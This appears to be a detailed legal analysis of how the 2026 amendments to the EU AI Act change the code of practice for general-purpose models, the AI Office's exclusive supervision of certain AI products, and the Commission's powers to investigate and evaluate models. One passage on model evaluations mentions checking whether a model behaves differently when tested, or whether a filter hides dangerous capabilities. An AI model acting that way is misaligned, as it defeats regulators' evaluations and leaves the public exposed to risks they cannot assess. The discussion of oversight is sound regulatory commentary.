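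The Commission was meanwhile preparing to enforce the model duties. According to PPC Land, it published detailed rules for supervising general-purpose models on 12 March, the day before the Council agreed its mandate, and invited comments until 9 April.

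## The changed legal status of the code of practice

The Digital Omnibus changed only one provision in the model chapter, Article 56(6), which deals with codes of practice. Until July 2026 the Commission could formally approve such a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. It can no longer do so, and the member states' representatives have less say in whether a code is good enough. The change mainly affects how providers can prove that they meet their duties.

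### The code and its signatories

The code of practice supplies the practical detail that Articles 53 and 55 leave out. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission, with comments from about a thousand participants. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for codes of practice (*Article 56*), but the Commission published this one on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. The Portuguese government lists it among the tools that support compliance and "do not constitute additional legislation" (*Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*).

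The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright offer all model providers a way to show that they comply with Article 53, according to the European Commission (2025). The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter describes what a copyright policy should contain. The third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk and covers Article 55. Its ten commitments include writing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents.

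The Commission published the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. It included about two dozen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no large Chinese developer. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI called the copyright provisions an overreach and signed only the safety and security chapter. It can therefore use the code to show that it complies with Article 55, but needs other evidence for Article 53.

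A code helps its signatories only if the authorities accept it. Under the 2024 Act, the AI Office and the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, had to assess whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission and the Board had both found the code adequate by 1 August 2025, the day before those duties began to apply.

### Three versions of Article 56(6)

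In the 2024 Act, Article 56(6) had two subparagraphs, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its website. The first required the AI Office and the Board to monitor codes, assess them and publish the result. The second allowed the Commission to "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity within the Union". To do this, the Commission had to adopt an implementing act, under a procedure in which a committee of member state representatives votes on the draft and can block it.

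The European Commission wanted to give up this approval power, and wrote in recital 23 of its proposal and in the explanatory memorandum that the Act should be amended to remove it. But the operative part of the proposal replaced only "the first subparagraph" of Article 56(6), and the power was in the second. If Parliament and the Council had adopted the proposal unchanged, the Commission would have kept the power.

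This was almost certainly a drafting slip. The Commission deleted other provisions explicitly, including Article 10(5) and Article 69(3), and could have done the same here. However, the slip affected more than one line. The Commission's new Article 50(7), on codes for marking generated content, refers to "Article 56(6), first subparagraph", which would be odd if only one subparagraph were left.

The recital could not have corrected the mistake, because a recital cannot delete a clear provision. The Commission could still have approved a code, but a company that objected would have quoted the Commission's own explanation against it.

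The Council of the European Union (2026) had corrected the error by its second draft of 12 February, which replaced all of paragraph 6. The third draft still contained the stray reference to a "first subparagraph" in Article 50(7), but the adopted law does not.

The Commission's wording for the new paragraph did not change in the negotiations. The legislators changed only the instruction introducing it, so that the new paragraph replaced both subparagraphs instead of one.

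| | 2024 Act | Proposal | Amending regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text replaced | – | First subparagraph | Whole paragraph |
| Who monitors whether participants achieve a code's objectives | AI Office and Board | Commission and Board | Commission and Board |
| Who assesses whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 | AI Office and Board | Commission, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion | Commission, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
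| Who publishes the assessment | AI Office and Board | Commission | Commission |
| Approval with general validity | Commission may approve by implementing act | Removed according to the recital, but still in the text | Removed |

### The AI Board's smaller role

The new paragraph refers to the Commission instead of the AI Office. Unlike the change to the Board's role, this makes no practical difference, because the Act's definitions already treat every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, as Osborne Clarke's marked copy shows.

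Under the 2024 Act, the AI Office and the Board assessed a code together, and there was no rule for what would happen if they disagreed. The Board could arguably have blocked a finding of adequacy by withholding its agreement. Now the Commission decides after taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. In EU law this phrase generally means that the Commission can depart from the opinion, but must consider it seriously and have good reasons for departing from it. The Board and the Commission still monitor together how well participants achieve a code's objectives.

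The national governments accepted this for the model code, even though their representatives sit on the Board. However, the Council's second and third drafts would have had the Commission and the Board jointly assess the code on marking generated content. The adopted law uses the "utmost account" wording for both codes.

A single decision-maker avoids deadlock, which is useful if the code needs frequent updates, but it also removes a check. A Commission that wanted to avoid a dispute with large developers, or with their home governments, could accept a weak revision of the code over the Board's objections. The Board's opinion would make that embarrassing but could not prevent it.

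### What signing is worth

Recital 41 of the amending regulation explains why codes no longer need formal approval. It keeps the wording of the Council's third draft on the codes' limited legal effect and the lack of a presumption of conformity. Such a presumption would shift the burden of proof to the Commission, whereas following the code only gives a provider good evidence of compliance.

The recital did not take this presumption away from signatories, because under Article 53(4) of the 2024 Act only harmonised standards gave it to providers. Providers could use a code to demonstrate compliance until such a standard was published. Article 55(2) has the same rule for the systemic-risk duties.

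The legislators' reasoning is somewhat circular. They treated the limited effect of codes as a reason not to approve them, but approval was the one step in Article 56 that might have given a code more effect. Their argument holds only if approval would have added little to that effect.

A provider that neither adheres to an "approved" code nor follows a harmonised standard must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means". The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56*, a compliance vendor's guide, correctly places this duty in Article 53(4). Now that the Commission cannot approve codes, a literal reader might conclude that even signatories have to show alternative means. The legislators ruled this out by writing in the recital that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". Changing the word "approved" in Articles 53 and 55 would have been safer, since a recital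 is weaker than an article, but the Commission is unlikely to argue that its own code has no value.

Suppose the Canadian developer from the earlier example signs the code, while a competitor with a similar model does not. The Commission asks both how they assess the risk that their models could help with cyberattacks. The Canadian developer can submit the safety framework and model report it prepared under the code. The Commission then mainly has to check whether the developer kept its commitments.

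The competitor has to explain its own method and show that it is adequate. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested that companies that reject the code compare their measures with it and identify the gaps, so the code is a benchmark for them too. The Commission also warned that they might receive more requests for information. According to the European Commission, companies that do not sign the code on marking generated content are in a similar position, except that market surveillance authorities judge their alternatives.

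| | Before 27 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under Articles 53 and 55 | Same for signatories and non-signatories | Same for signatories and non-signatories |
| How a signatory can show compliance | By following the code | By following the code |
| How a non-signatory can show compliance | By a harmonised standard or other adequate means | By a harmonised standard or other adequate means |
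| Presumption of conformity from the code | No | No |
| Commission considers commitments in the code when setting a fine | Yes | Yes |
| Commission could approve the code formally | Yes | No |

Only the last row differs. The Canadian developer would have had the same reasons to sign in June 2026 as in October.

### Whether the change weakens the systemic-risk rules

The amendment may have weakened the Commission by removing its power to give the code general validity. Article 55 relies heavily on the code for its practical content, and some developers have not signed it. If general validity would have made the code's safety and security chapter binding on them, the Commission has lost its simplest way of holding every developer to the same standard.

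The Act does not define general validity, but there is some support for reading it as binding on every provider. In recital 117 of the 2024 Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 117*, the legislators presented approval of a code and "common rules" as alternatives. Common rules are binding provisions that the Commission can write itself to implement Articles 53 and 55. Because these rules bind every provider, the legislators may have meant approval to do the same.

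Article 53(4) is strong evidence that approval did not make the code compulsory. It allows providers that do not adhere to an approved code to comply by other means, which would make no sense if they had to follow the code. Under Article 56(7), the AI Office can only "invite" providers to adhere. The General Data Protection Regulation also uses the phrase "general validity" for codes of conduct that the Commission extends across the EU, and companies can still choose whether to join those. General validity under the AI Act probably worked in the same way.

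Approval would still have given signatories a formal legal act to rely on, which the Commission could not easily have disregarded in a particular case. A national court hearing a claim against a developer might also have given more weight to an approved code. But recognition "within the Union" matters most when 27 national authorities might each take a different view. Because the Commission alone supervises models, approval would mostly have confirmed what the Commission had already decided.

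The Commission does not appear to have had serious plans to use the power. It had a finished code in July 2025 and a finding of adequacy by 1 August, so it could have started the approval procedure then. Instead, on 19 November, less than four months later, it proposed to abolish the power. It may have wanted to avoid a committee vote on a document that several companies disliked, or it may have seen no benefit in approval. The proposal gave only the general reason that the Commission should set harmonised conditions by implementing act only where strictly necessary.

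The Commission keeps the power to set common rules, which is more important for the systemic-risk regime. The amending regulation does not change Article 56(9), which allows the Commission to set these rules if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds a code inadequate after assessing it under paragraph 6. The code was finished in time, so the Commission can now act only on the second ground.

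It is not entirely certain that a finding of inadequacy made today would count. In Article 56(9), the date of 2 August 2025 applies only to finalising the code. In recital 117, the legislators wrote "by the time this Regulation becomes applicable" before mentioning either an unfinished or an inadequate code, which could mean that the Commission also had to find the code inadequate by then. The article is the better guide because it is the binding text. The Commission also has to keep monitoring codes after its first assessment, and a code that was adequate in 2025 may not cover the risks of models released in 2028.

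The amendment may make common rules slightly easier to adopt, because the Commission no longer needs the Board to agree that a code is inadequate. The Commission would still have to submit its draft rules to the committee of member state representatives, so governments would keep a formal vote on any binding rules.

Common rules would not help, however, if the code were good but an important developer refused to follow it. The Commission could hardly declare the code inadequate for that reason alone, and doing so would undermine the companies that had signed it. It would have to examine the developer's own safety measures and, if they fell short, enforce Article 55 against that developer.

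## Which AI products the AI Office now supervises

The omnibus amended Article 75, which is about AI systems, to give the AI Office exclusive competence over certain products built on general-purpose models or placed inside very large online platforms. The Commission was already the only authority for the duties on the models themselves, under Article 88 of the 2024 Act. National authorities never supervised the models, though reports of the AI Office's new "exclusive competence" can suggest that they did until July 2026.

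Suppose the Canadian developer from the earlier examples releases a chatbot built on its model. If the developer fails to publish a summary of the model's training content, it breaches a duty on models, and the Commission can act under Article 88. If the chatbot does not make clear that users are talking to a machine, the developer breaches a duty on systems, and the AI Office can act under Article 75. The same officials might handle both cases, but they would use different powers and a different article on fines in each.

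### How Article 75(1) changed

The 2024 Act gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. Article 75(1) did not expressly remove national authorities' powers over that system. A recital said that supervision should take place at EU level in such cases to avoid overlapping competences, but a recital is a weak basis for telling a national authority to stop an investigation. The AI Office and a national authority could therefore both have questioned a developer about the same chatbot.

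The European Commission's proposal made the AI Office "exclusively competent" for these systems. It excluded AI systems related to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, so that the authorities for medical devices or toys would keep their role. It also added AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission described this addition as a clarification, but it was more than that, because Article 75 had no provision on platforms.

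The proposal kept the condition that "the same provider" had developed both the model and the system. A provider is normally a single company, so a group that trained its model in one subsidiary and built its chatbot in another might have fallen outside the rule. By its second draft, of 12 February, the Council of the European Union had extended the rule to providers that belong to the same undertaking and added an exception for critical infrastructure.

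The same draft also covered deployers, whom the proposal had not mentioned. On a broad reading, the proposal would have required the AI Office to check how every hospital, school and town hall in the EU used a chatbot whose provider had also developed the model. The Council limited the Office's competence to providers' obligations, and included deployers only if they belonged to the same undertaking as the provider. In the second draft, this limit did not yet apply to systems on platforms.

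In its third draft, of 5 March, the Council of the European Union split the paragraph into two points, one for systems from the same developer as their model and one for systems on platforms. It applied the limit on deployers to both points and added exceptions for systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities, judicial authorities and financial institutions. The mandate that the governments agreed on 13 March still included these exceptions, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*.

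Parliament's contribution is harder to identify. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) listed the division of work between the AI Office and national authorities among the key points of both institutions' negotiating positions. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* records that the deal of 7 May kept the Council's approach of naming specific exceptions. But the final text's exception for the courts differs from the Council's version. The Council's mandate still referred to judicial authorities, so the negotiators probably changed this in the talks with Parliament, but it is unclear which side asked for it.

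| | 2024 Act | Proposal | Council's third draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office's competence | Powers of a market surveillance authority | Exclusive | Exclusive | Exclusive |
| Who developed model and system | Same provider | Same provider | Same provider or same undertaking | Same provider or same undertaking |
| Exceptions to the same-developer rule | None | Annex I products | Annex I products; critical infrastructure; systems provided by police, border and judicial authorities and financial institutions | Annex I products; critical infrastructure; systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions under Article 74(6); administration of justice |
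| Systems on very large platforms and search engines | No separate rule | Included | Included | Included |
| Deployers | No separate rule | No separate rule | Only within the provider's undertaking | Only within the provider's undertaking |

### Products from the developer of the model

Article 75(1)(a), as adopted in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers systems based on a general-purpose model when the same provider, or providers in the same undertaking, developed both the system and the model. The Act does not define "undertaking". In EU competition law, the word means an economic unit, and a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls normally count as one. Without the reference to undertakings, a group could have changed a product's supervisor by moving the product to another subsidiary.

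The wording leaves some doubt about companies with looser ties. A cloud company might own a large minority stake in a model developer and sell an assistant built on that developer's model. The two are probably separate undertakings, unless the cloud company has decisive influence over the developer. If they are separate, a national authority would still supervise the assistant, even though the two companies might work together more closely than some subsidiaries do with their parent companies.

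One of the four exceptions, for Annex I products, is broad because it covers any AI system "related to" such a product. It applies to both sections of the annex, so AI in machines did not come under the AI Office when legislators moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

The exception for critical infrastructure refers to point 2 of Annex III, which covers systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The exception therefore does not cover a system that helps a water company write letters to customers.

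The exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions is less clear. It applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but Article 74(6) covers only financial institutions. It makes national financial supervisors responsible for high-risk systems that regulated institutions provide or use in direct connection with their financial services. Read literally, the condition would give police and border authorities an exception they could never use. It is better read as applying only to financial institutions. The Council's third draft supports this reading, because a similar condition in that draft, on internal governance rules under financial services law, clearly applied only to financial institutions.

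Even on that reading, the exception is narrow because it covers only systems that these bodies provide themselves. The AI Office could have authority over a police force's system only if the force, or an undertaking it belongs to, had developed both the system and a general-purpose model. Few police forces train such models, though a large banking group might. If a model developer sells banks a tool for rating loan applicants, the developer is the provider and the exception does not apply. The AI Office then supervises the tool, while the financial supervisor checks how each bank uses it.

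The exception for the administration of justice covers systems intended for that purpose, whoever provides them. In the Council's third draft, it covered systems provided by judicial authorities. If a model developer sells judges a tool for researching case law and applying it to the facts, the third draft would have put the tool under the AI Office, but the adopted text leaves it with a national authority. The same point of Annex III also lists systems intended to influence elections, but the exception does not extend to them, so the AI Office supervises an election tool if its provider also developed the model.

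Outside the list in Article 75(1), systems that EU institutions provide or use remain under the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own data protection authority.

### Products on very large platforms

Article 75(1)(b) covers AI systems that are, or are integrated into, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, generally once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. It already supervises compliance with the special duties that law places on them.

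This rule applies regardless of who developed the model. If a social network licenses a model from an unrelated company, the AI Office still supervises the assistant the network builds with it. The rule also covers systems that don't run on a general-purpose model, such as an algorithm that a platform trained only to rank videos, if they meet the Act's definition of an AI system. This is why the article's new heading refers to "AI systems", where the 2024 heading referred to general-purpose AI systems.

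The four exceptions belong to point (a) and do not apply to platforms. Suppose a bank provides a credit check that an online marketplace builds into its checkout. Article 74(6) would put a high-risk system of this kind under the national financial supervisor if it were used outside the platform, but the wording of Article 75(1)(b) suggests that the AI Office supervises it within the marketplace. The bank could argue that Article 74(6) is the more specific rule, or that its system is only linked to the marketplace and not integrated into it. The Act does not define "integrated", which could lead to disputes as platforms add more services from other companies.

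The European Commission justified the platform rule by its existing role under the Digital Services Act. It argued that a single authority could coherently supervise the platform, the AI system inside it and the underlying model. In the third draft, the Council of the European Union also cited the reach of these services and their potential to cause "complex and large societal harms".

A platform's obligations under the Digital Services Act and the AI Act overlap. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services and to undergo independent audits. Recital 32 of the amending regulation makes these duties the "first point of entry" for assessing AI on a platform. The Commission staff who enforce the Digital Services Act start with the platform's own risk assessment and can ask the AI Office for its opinion. The AI Office can still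 investigate a breach of the AI Act afterwards. If authorities fine a platform under both laws for the same conduct, the total should be proportionate.

The recital also limits this cooperation by allowing the Commission to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A platform could hand over an internal study of its chatbot in a Digital Services Act case and then refuse to let the AI Office rely on it. The AI Office would then have to request the study again under its own powers. The consent requirement protects the company's rights of defence, but it also makes having a single supervisor less useful than the Commission's argument suggests.

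### Six cases

The table shows how these rules apply to six products. The first four use the Canadian developer's model. The fifth uses a model that the platform licenses from an unrelated company. The sixth is the Canadian developer's system for detecting dangerous overloads in a power grid and disconnecting lines to prevent accidents.

| Case | Supervisor of the model | Supervisor of the system's provider | Supervisor of the deployer |
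|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office if the developer's group uses it |
| A hospital using that chatbot | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
| A recruitment tool that an outside firm builds on the model | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
| An assistant made by the developer's sister company | AI Office | AI Office | National authority, unless the deployer is in the same group |
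| An assistant inside a designated platform | AI Office | AI Office | National authority, unless the deployer is in the provider's group |
| A safety system for a power grid | AI Office | National authority | National authority |

The AI Office would also supervise the chatbot if the developer sold a version for ranking job applicants, because recruitment is a high-risk use but not one of the exceptions. The duties for high-risk systems begin later, so for now the AI Office mainly has to check the chatbot against the Act's bans and transparency rules.

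Suppose doctors at a hospital use the chatbot to draft letters to patients. The hospital is a deployer outside the developer's group, so a national authority supervises how the hospital uses the chatbot. If the authority finds that the fault lies in the chatbot, it cannot take over the case against the developer.

The chatbot can move to another supervisor if its purpose changes. If the hospital adapts it to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, this high-risk purpose makes the hospital the provider of the resulting system. Because the hospital did not develop the model, a national authority supervises the system. If the developer instead markets the chatbot as a medical device for diagnosing illness, the chatbot becomes an Annex I product and also falls under a national authority.

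The outside firm is the provider of the recruitment tool and belongs to a different undertaking from the model developer, so a national authority supervises the tool. The AI Office supervises the developer's rival product for ranking applicants. An employer choosing between the two products may find that the two authorities interpret the same requirement differently. The AI Board can reduce such differences but cannot impose a common decision.

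The national authority may also need to know whether a biased ranking comes from the tool or the model, and the model developer may refuse to say. Article 75(3), which the omnibus did not change, lets the authority ask the AI Office to enforce access to information about the model. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant.

In the sister company case, the AI Office supervises the assistant because of the words "same undertaking". Under the proposal, the sister company would probably have been a different provider, so a national authority would have supervised the assistant.

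The AI Office would still supervise the assistant if the platform had developed its own model, because point (a) would then apply too. A retailer that uses the assistant to answer customers' questions is a deployer outside the platform's group, so national authorities continue to supervise that use.

An AI system that prevents accidents on the power grid is a safety component, so it falls under the exception for critical infrastructure. If the same developer made a tool that only forecasts demand to cut costs, that tool would probably fall outside the exception and under the AI Office. Under recital 7, systems that solely optimise performance or improve efficiency do not fulfil a safety function. National authorities would supervise the grid operator's use of both systems, but the developer would answer to the AI Office for the forecasting tool and to another authority for the safety system.

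### The case for one supervisor

The main official argument for centralising supervision was that it would be coherent with the Commission's existing role over general-purpose AI models. The Council of the European Union made this argument in its third draft, and the legislators kept it in recital 31 of the adopted law.

The argument for a single supervisor is strong for a developer's own chatbot. A dangerous answer may come from the model's training, the developer's added instructions or a failed filter. An authority that can examine only the product may struggle to find the cause, and the developer could give it one explanation and the AI Office another. A single supervisor can compare the product with the model documentation and the safety tests. The argument is much weaker for an algorithm that a platform trained only to rank videos, because there is no general-purpose model to examine.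 In that case, the link with the Digital Services Act has to justify the rule.

Expertise is another reason to centralise supervision. Testing a large model takes specialists whom every supervisor wants to hire, and it makes little sense for 27 countries to compete for them to examine the same product. The European Commission also pointed out that member states would save money on systems they no longer had to supervise. However, the legislators evidently did not assume that the AI Office would have the expertise it needed, since they asked for permanent staff with in-depth technical knowledge.

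Supporters of centralisation kept the AI Office's exclusive competence and the platform rule. They also gained an extension to companies in the same undertaking, which the Commission had not proposed. The Council added this extension, although governments there had limited the AI Office's role elsewhere. Without it, a group could have avoided the Office's supervision.

### The case for national supervision

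The most direct opposition in Parliament was Amendment 318, which would have kept the 2024 rules but failed. The governments accepted the AI Office's exclusive competence in principle but negotiated over its limits.

The member states chose areas close to the core of what a state does, including policing, border control, the courts and electricity supply. Few governments would want a Commission office to have the final say over the AI systems used there. A Council of the European Union working paper summarising the Council's changes described the list as the cases "where national authorities remain competent".

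The Council's stated reason for the exceptions was sectoral knowledge. According to its recital, national authorities should remain responsible in certain cases, notably where specific sectoral supervision exists. A medical device authority knows how devices fail, and a financial supervisor already inspects banks. The exceptions cover most cases where a specialised authority exists, but the legislators did not apply the principle consistently. The AI Office supervises a loan-rating tool from a model developer, although the financial supervisor knows far more about lending. The exception depends on whether a bank provided the tool, which has little to do with which authority can best judge it.

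Sectoral knowledge also influenced the rules on testing products before sale. The Commission had proposed to organise and carry out the required third-party assessments itself, with the option of delegating them. The adopted text makes the AI Office responsible for these assessments but requires the Commission to entrust them to notified bodies, the specialised testing organisations designated under the Act.

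Another objection to supervision by the AI Office is its distance from users. A patient or job applicant is more likely to know about a national authority, and can deal with it in their own language. That authority can also see how a product works in local hospitals and firms. The legislators did not state this argument, but they responded to it by leaving most deployers under national supervision. Otherwise, the AI Office might have become responsible for many thousands of organisations that it had no practical way to visit.

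The adopted text also gives national authorities a role in cases against providers. The AI Office must pass on reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. It must give notice before it takes a product off a national market. The European Parliament and Council of the EU also agreed that the Office must consult national authorities "where appropriate", a change from the Council's third draft, under which it "may consult" them.

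A national authority that suspects a breach can also ask the AI Office to act, a right that was not in Article 75 of the third draft. The request must name the company, describe the facts and give well-founded reasons. The Office must take "utmost account" of it and say within four months whether it will use its powers, explaining why if it refuses. Four months is a long time if a chatbot is giving patients dangerous advice, and the deadline is only for deciding whether to act. Meanwhile, the national authority can act against the hospital that uses the chatbot, but it cannot order the developer to fix it.

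## What the AI Office may do to products and to models

Since the summer of 2026 the AI Office has had two sets of enforcement powers. For the products it supervises, it uses Articles 75a to 75d, which the omnibus added to the Act. For general-purpose models, the Commission uses Articles 91 to 93 and 101, which the omnibus left unchanged. Only the product powers include inspections of business premises and daily penalties. The powers over models give deeper technical access, including to source code and model weights (the values a network has learned in training).

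### Powers the Commission would have defined itself

The European Commission's proposal gave the AI Office the general powers of a market surveillance authority over products, but left its enforcement powers and procedures to be defined in a later implementing act. The Commission would therefore have written much of the rules for its own office, including those on fines, within the ceilings of Article 99.

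This would have been legally risky. Under the EU treaties, an implementing act can settle how a law is applied, but the essential elements have to be in the law itself. A company facing a fine or a search could have argued that the Commission had given itself powers that only Parliament and the Council could grant.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU avoided this problem by writing the powers into the Act. They left only some procedural details to implementing acts, such as access to the case file and when limitation periods stop running. They also noted in recital 33 that the Office may not use a general power from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's market surveillance law, to avoid the limits on a more specific one.

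### A case against a product, step by step

Suppose the Canadian developer from the earlier examples has a worldwide turnover of EUR 10 billion, and its chatbot tells users it is human. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain under Article 85 of the Act. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission has set up a complaint tool for systems the Office supervises. The Office can also act on its own initiative.

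The Office can ask a developer for information without opening an investigation. The developer can ignore a simple request, but a false or misleading answer can lead to a fine. If the Office requests the information by decision, the developer must answer, but can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the EU. The Office can also order the developer to give it access to the chatbot, explain how it works and keep relevant data. For high-risk systems, the Act also gives access to training data and, if other checks are not enough, to source code.

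Officials can inspect remotely or on site. On site, they can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, if necessary with the police. The officials can only enter premises in the EU, so if the Canadian developer has no office there, the Office has to rely on remote inspection and information requests.

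Some countries require a judge to authorise such a search. The judge can check whether the measures are arbitrary or excessive and ask the Office to explain its suspicions, but cannot demand its case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision is lawful. EU competition law divides the work between courts in the same way.

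**Investigation.** The AI Office can formally open an investigation once it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach, and must then notify the company. The company may learn of the Office's suspicions well before then, because the Office can request information and carry out inspections before opening an investigation.

**Commitments.** Once the investigation is open, the developer can offer a remedy, such as a permanent notice that users are talking to a machine. The Office can make this commitment binding and end the case without finding a breach. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the developer breaks its commitment or the decision was based on incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the Office considers the offer inadequate, it must reject the offer in a reasoned decision at the end of the proceedings.

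**Finding of non-compliance.** If there is no settlement, the Office sends the developer its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. The developer has a right to respond and to see the file, with protection for business secrets. The Office can then establish a breach, set a deadline for correcting it and impose a fine. If it finds no grounds for such a decision, it must close the case.

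**Periodic penalties.** The Office can impose daily payments to make a company answer a compulsory request, submit to an inspection, keep a binding commitment or correct a breach. These payments are separate from the fine and continue until the company complies.

The AI Office can restrict a product, withdraw it from the market or order a recall, using powers from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. For an online chatbot, this would in practice mean blocking access for users in the EU. The Office can take these measures whether or not it imposes a fine.

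The Office has to publish its decisions on commitments and breaches, including the company's name and any penalty. It has five years to act after a breach ends. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### What the Office owes national authorities

National authorities send their reasoned requests for action through their country's single point of contact for the Act, and the Office must answer within four months. If the Office opens a case, it must report major developments and the outcome. Recital 34 gives the opening of proceedings, a fine and a withdrawal from the market as examples of such developments.

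A shorter provision on such requests, Article 75a(2), lets an authority write to the Office if it merely "has reason to suspect" a breach, whereas Article 75(2a) requires "well-founded and sufficient reasons" and a description of the facts. Only Article 75(2a) includes the four-month deadline, so an authority that wants a timely answer should meet its stricter requirements.

The Office must give notice before it restricts or withdraws a product. A national authority can then object but cannot veto the measure. The Office must also inform the authority in the country where a company or its representative is based before it inspects the company, and must send that authority a copy of any information request.

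Providers of high-risk systems under the Office's supervision generally have 15 days to report a serious incident. The Office must pass the report on to the authority in the provider's or representative's country. If the Canadian developer has a representative in Ireland and its recruitment tool causes a serious incident in Poland, the Office must inform the Irish authority. It can also inform the Polish authority, but Article 75(1a) does not require it to.

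National authorities must in turn help the Office with inspections, and one of them must assist if the Office needs access to a public authority's data or AI system. They can also investigate on the Office's behalf or lend it experts.

### Assessment before sale

The Act requires an outside body to assess certain high-risk systems before sale. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or emotions, currently need this assessment. A developer's chatbot or recruitment tool does not need one.

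The European Commission had proposed that it "may entrust" this work to notified bodies for systems under the AI Office's supervision. Under the adopted Article 75(1e), the Commission "shall entrust" the work to them, but it can immediately withdraw the task from a body that performs it badly. The provider pays the notified body directly.

The change means the Office does not need its own product-testing laboratory. It also reduces a conflict of interest, since the Office might otherwise have had to investigate a product its own staff had approved.

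However, the Commission lost the fallback of doing the assessments itself. If there are too few testing bodies when the high-risk rules begin to apply, a provider may have to wait to sell its product. Delays in designating these bodies were among the reasons for the omnibus.

General-purpose models do not go through an equivalent assessment. A developer can release even a model with systemic risk without an outside body's approval, although it must do its own evaluation.

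### What the Commission can do to a model

The Commission normally begins a model case with a request for information under Article 91. It can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. Unlike Article 75a, Article 91 does not distinguish between voluntary and compulsory requests. A provider has to answer, and can be fined if it does not.

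Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Office may do this either when it lacks enough information to assess compliance or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Investigating systemic risks does not require suspicion that the provider has broken the law.

The Commission may request access to a model through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or other technical means, "including source code", according to Blue Note Logic's *Article 92*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July and in force since 10 August, sets out the details. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal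 state while it runs. It can also require at least the same access as the provider's employees have.

An evaluator who can only type questions into a chatbot may not notice that a filter is hiding a dangerous capability. With access to the model's weights, the evaluator could test the model without the filter or look for signs that it behaves differently when tested. The Commission can also have the provider switch off logs that would show which tests the evaluators run, so that the provider cannot prepare the model for them.

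Outside experts can carry out the evaluation. The Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. The rule is a sensible safeguard but may still exclude some of the best candidates, because few organisations can test the most advanced models and many of them work with the developers.

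Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

The Commission can open proceedings to impose a fine under Article 101. Before imposing one, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file, but they must not show the provider confidential documents. The time limit for a fine is five years. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts it, up to a total of ten years, excluding any time the case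 is before the Court of Justice.

### Emergency measures and models before release

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens fining proceedings. There must be initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest protected by the Act.

A provider could challenge this power because neither of the articles on which the Commission based the regulation, 92(6) and 101(6), mentions emergency bans. They let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets out how to do so in urgent cases. This argument is reasonable, but the power would be harder to challenge if the legislators had put it in the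 Act, as they did with the powers over products.

It is also uncertain how early the Commission can intervene. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The emergency power supports this view, since it includes preventing a model from reaching the market. But Article 2(8) excludes research and development, and an implementing regulation cannot override that exclusion. A provider still testing its model internally could therefore cite it to refuse access.

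### The two sets of powers compared

| | Products under the AI Office | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Own initiative, complaint or request from a national authority; reasonable suspicion to open an investigation | Need to assess compliance; for an evaluation, insufficient information or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Information requests | Voluntary or compulsory | Compulsory |
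| Technical access | The system and explanations of it; for high-risk systems, also training data and, as a last resort, source code | API, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure |
| Inspection of premises | Yes, in the EU | No |
| Outside assessment before sale | For some high-risk systems | No |
| Remedies | Binding commitments, corrective orders, restriction, withdrawal, recall | Binding commitments, compliance and risk-reduction measures, restriction, withdrawal, recall |
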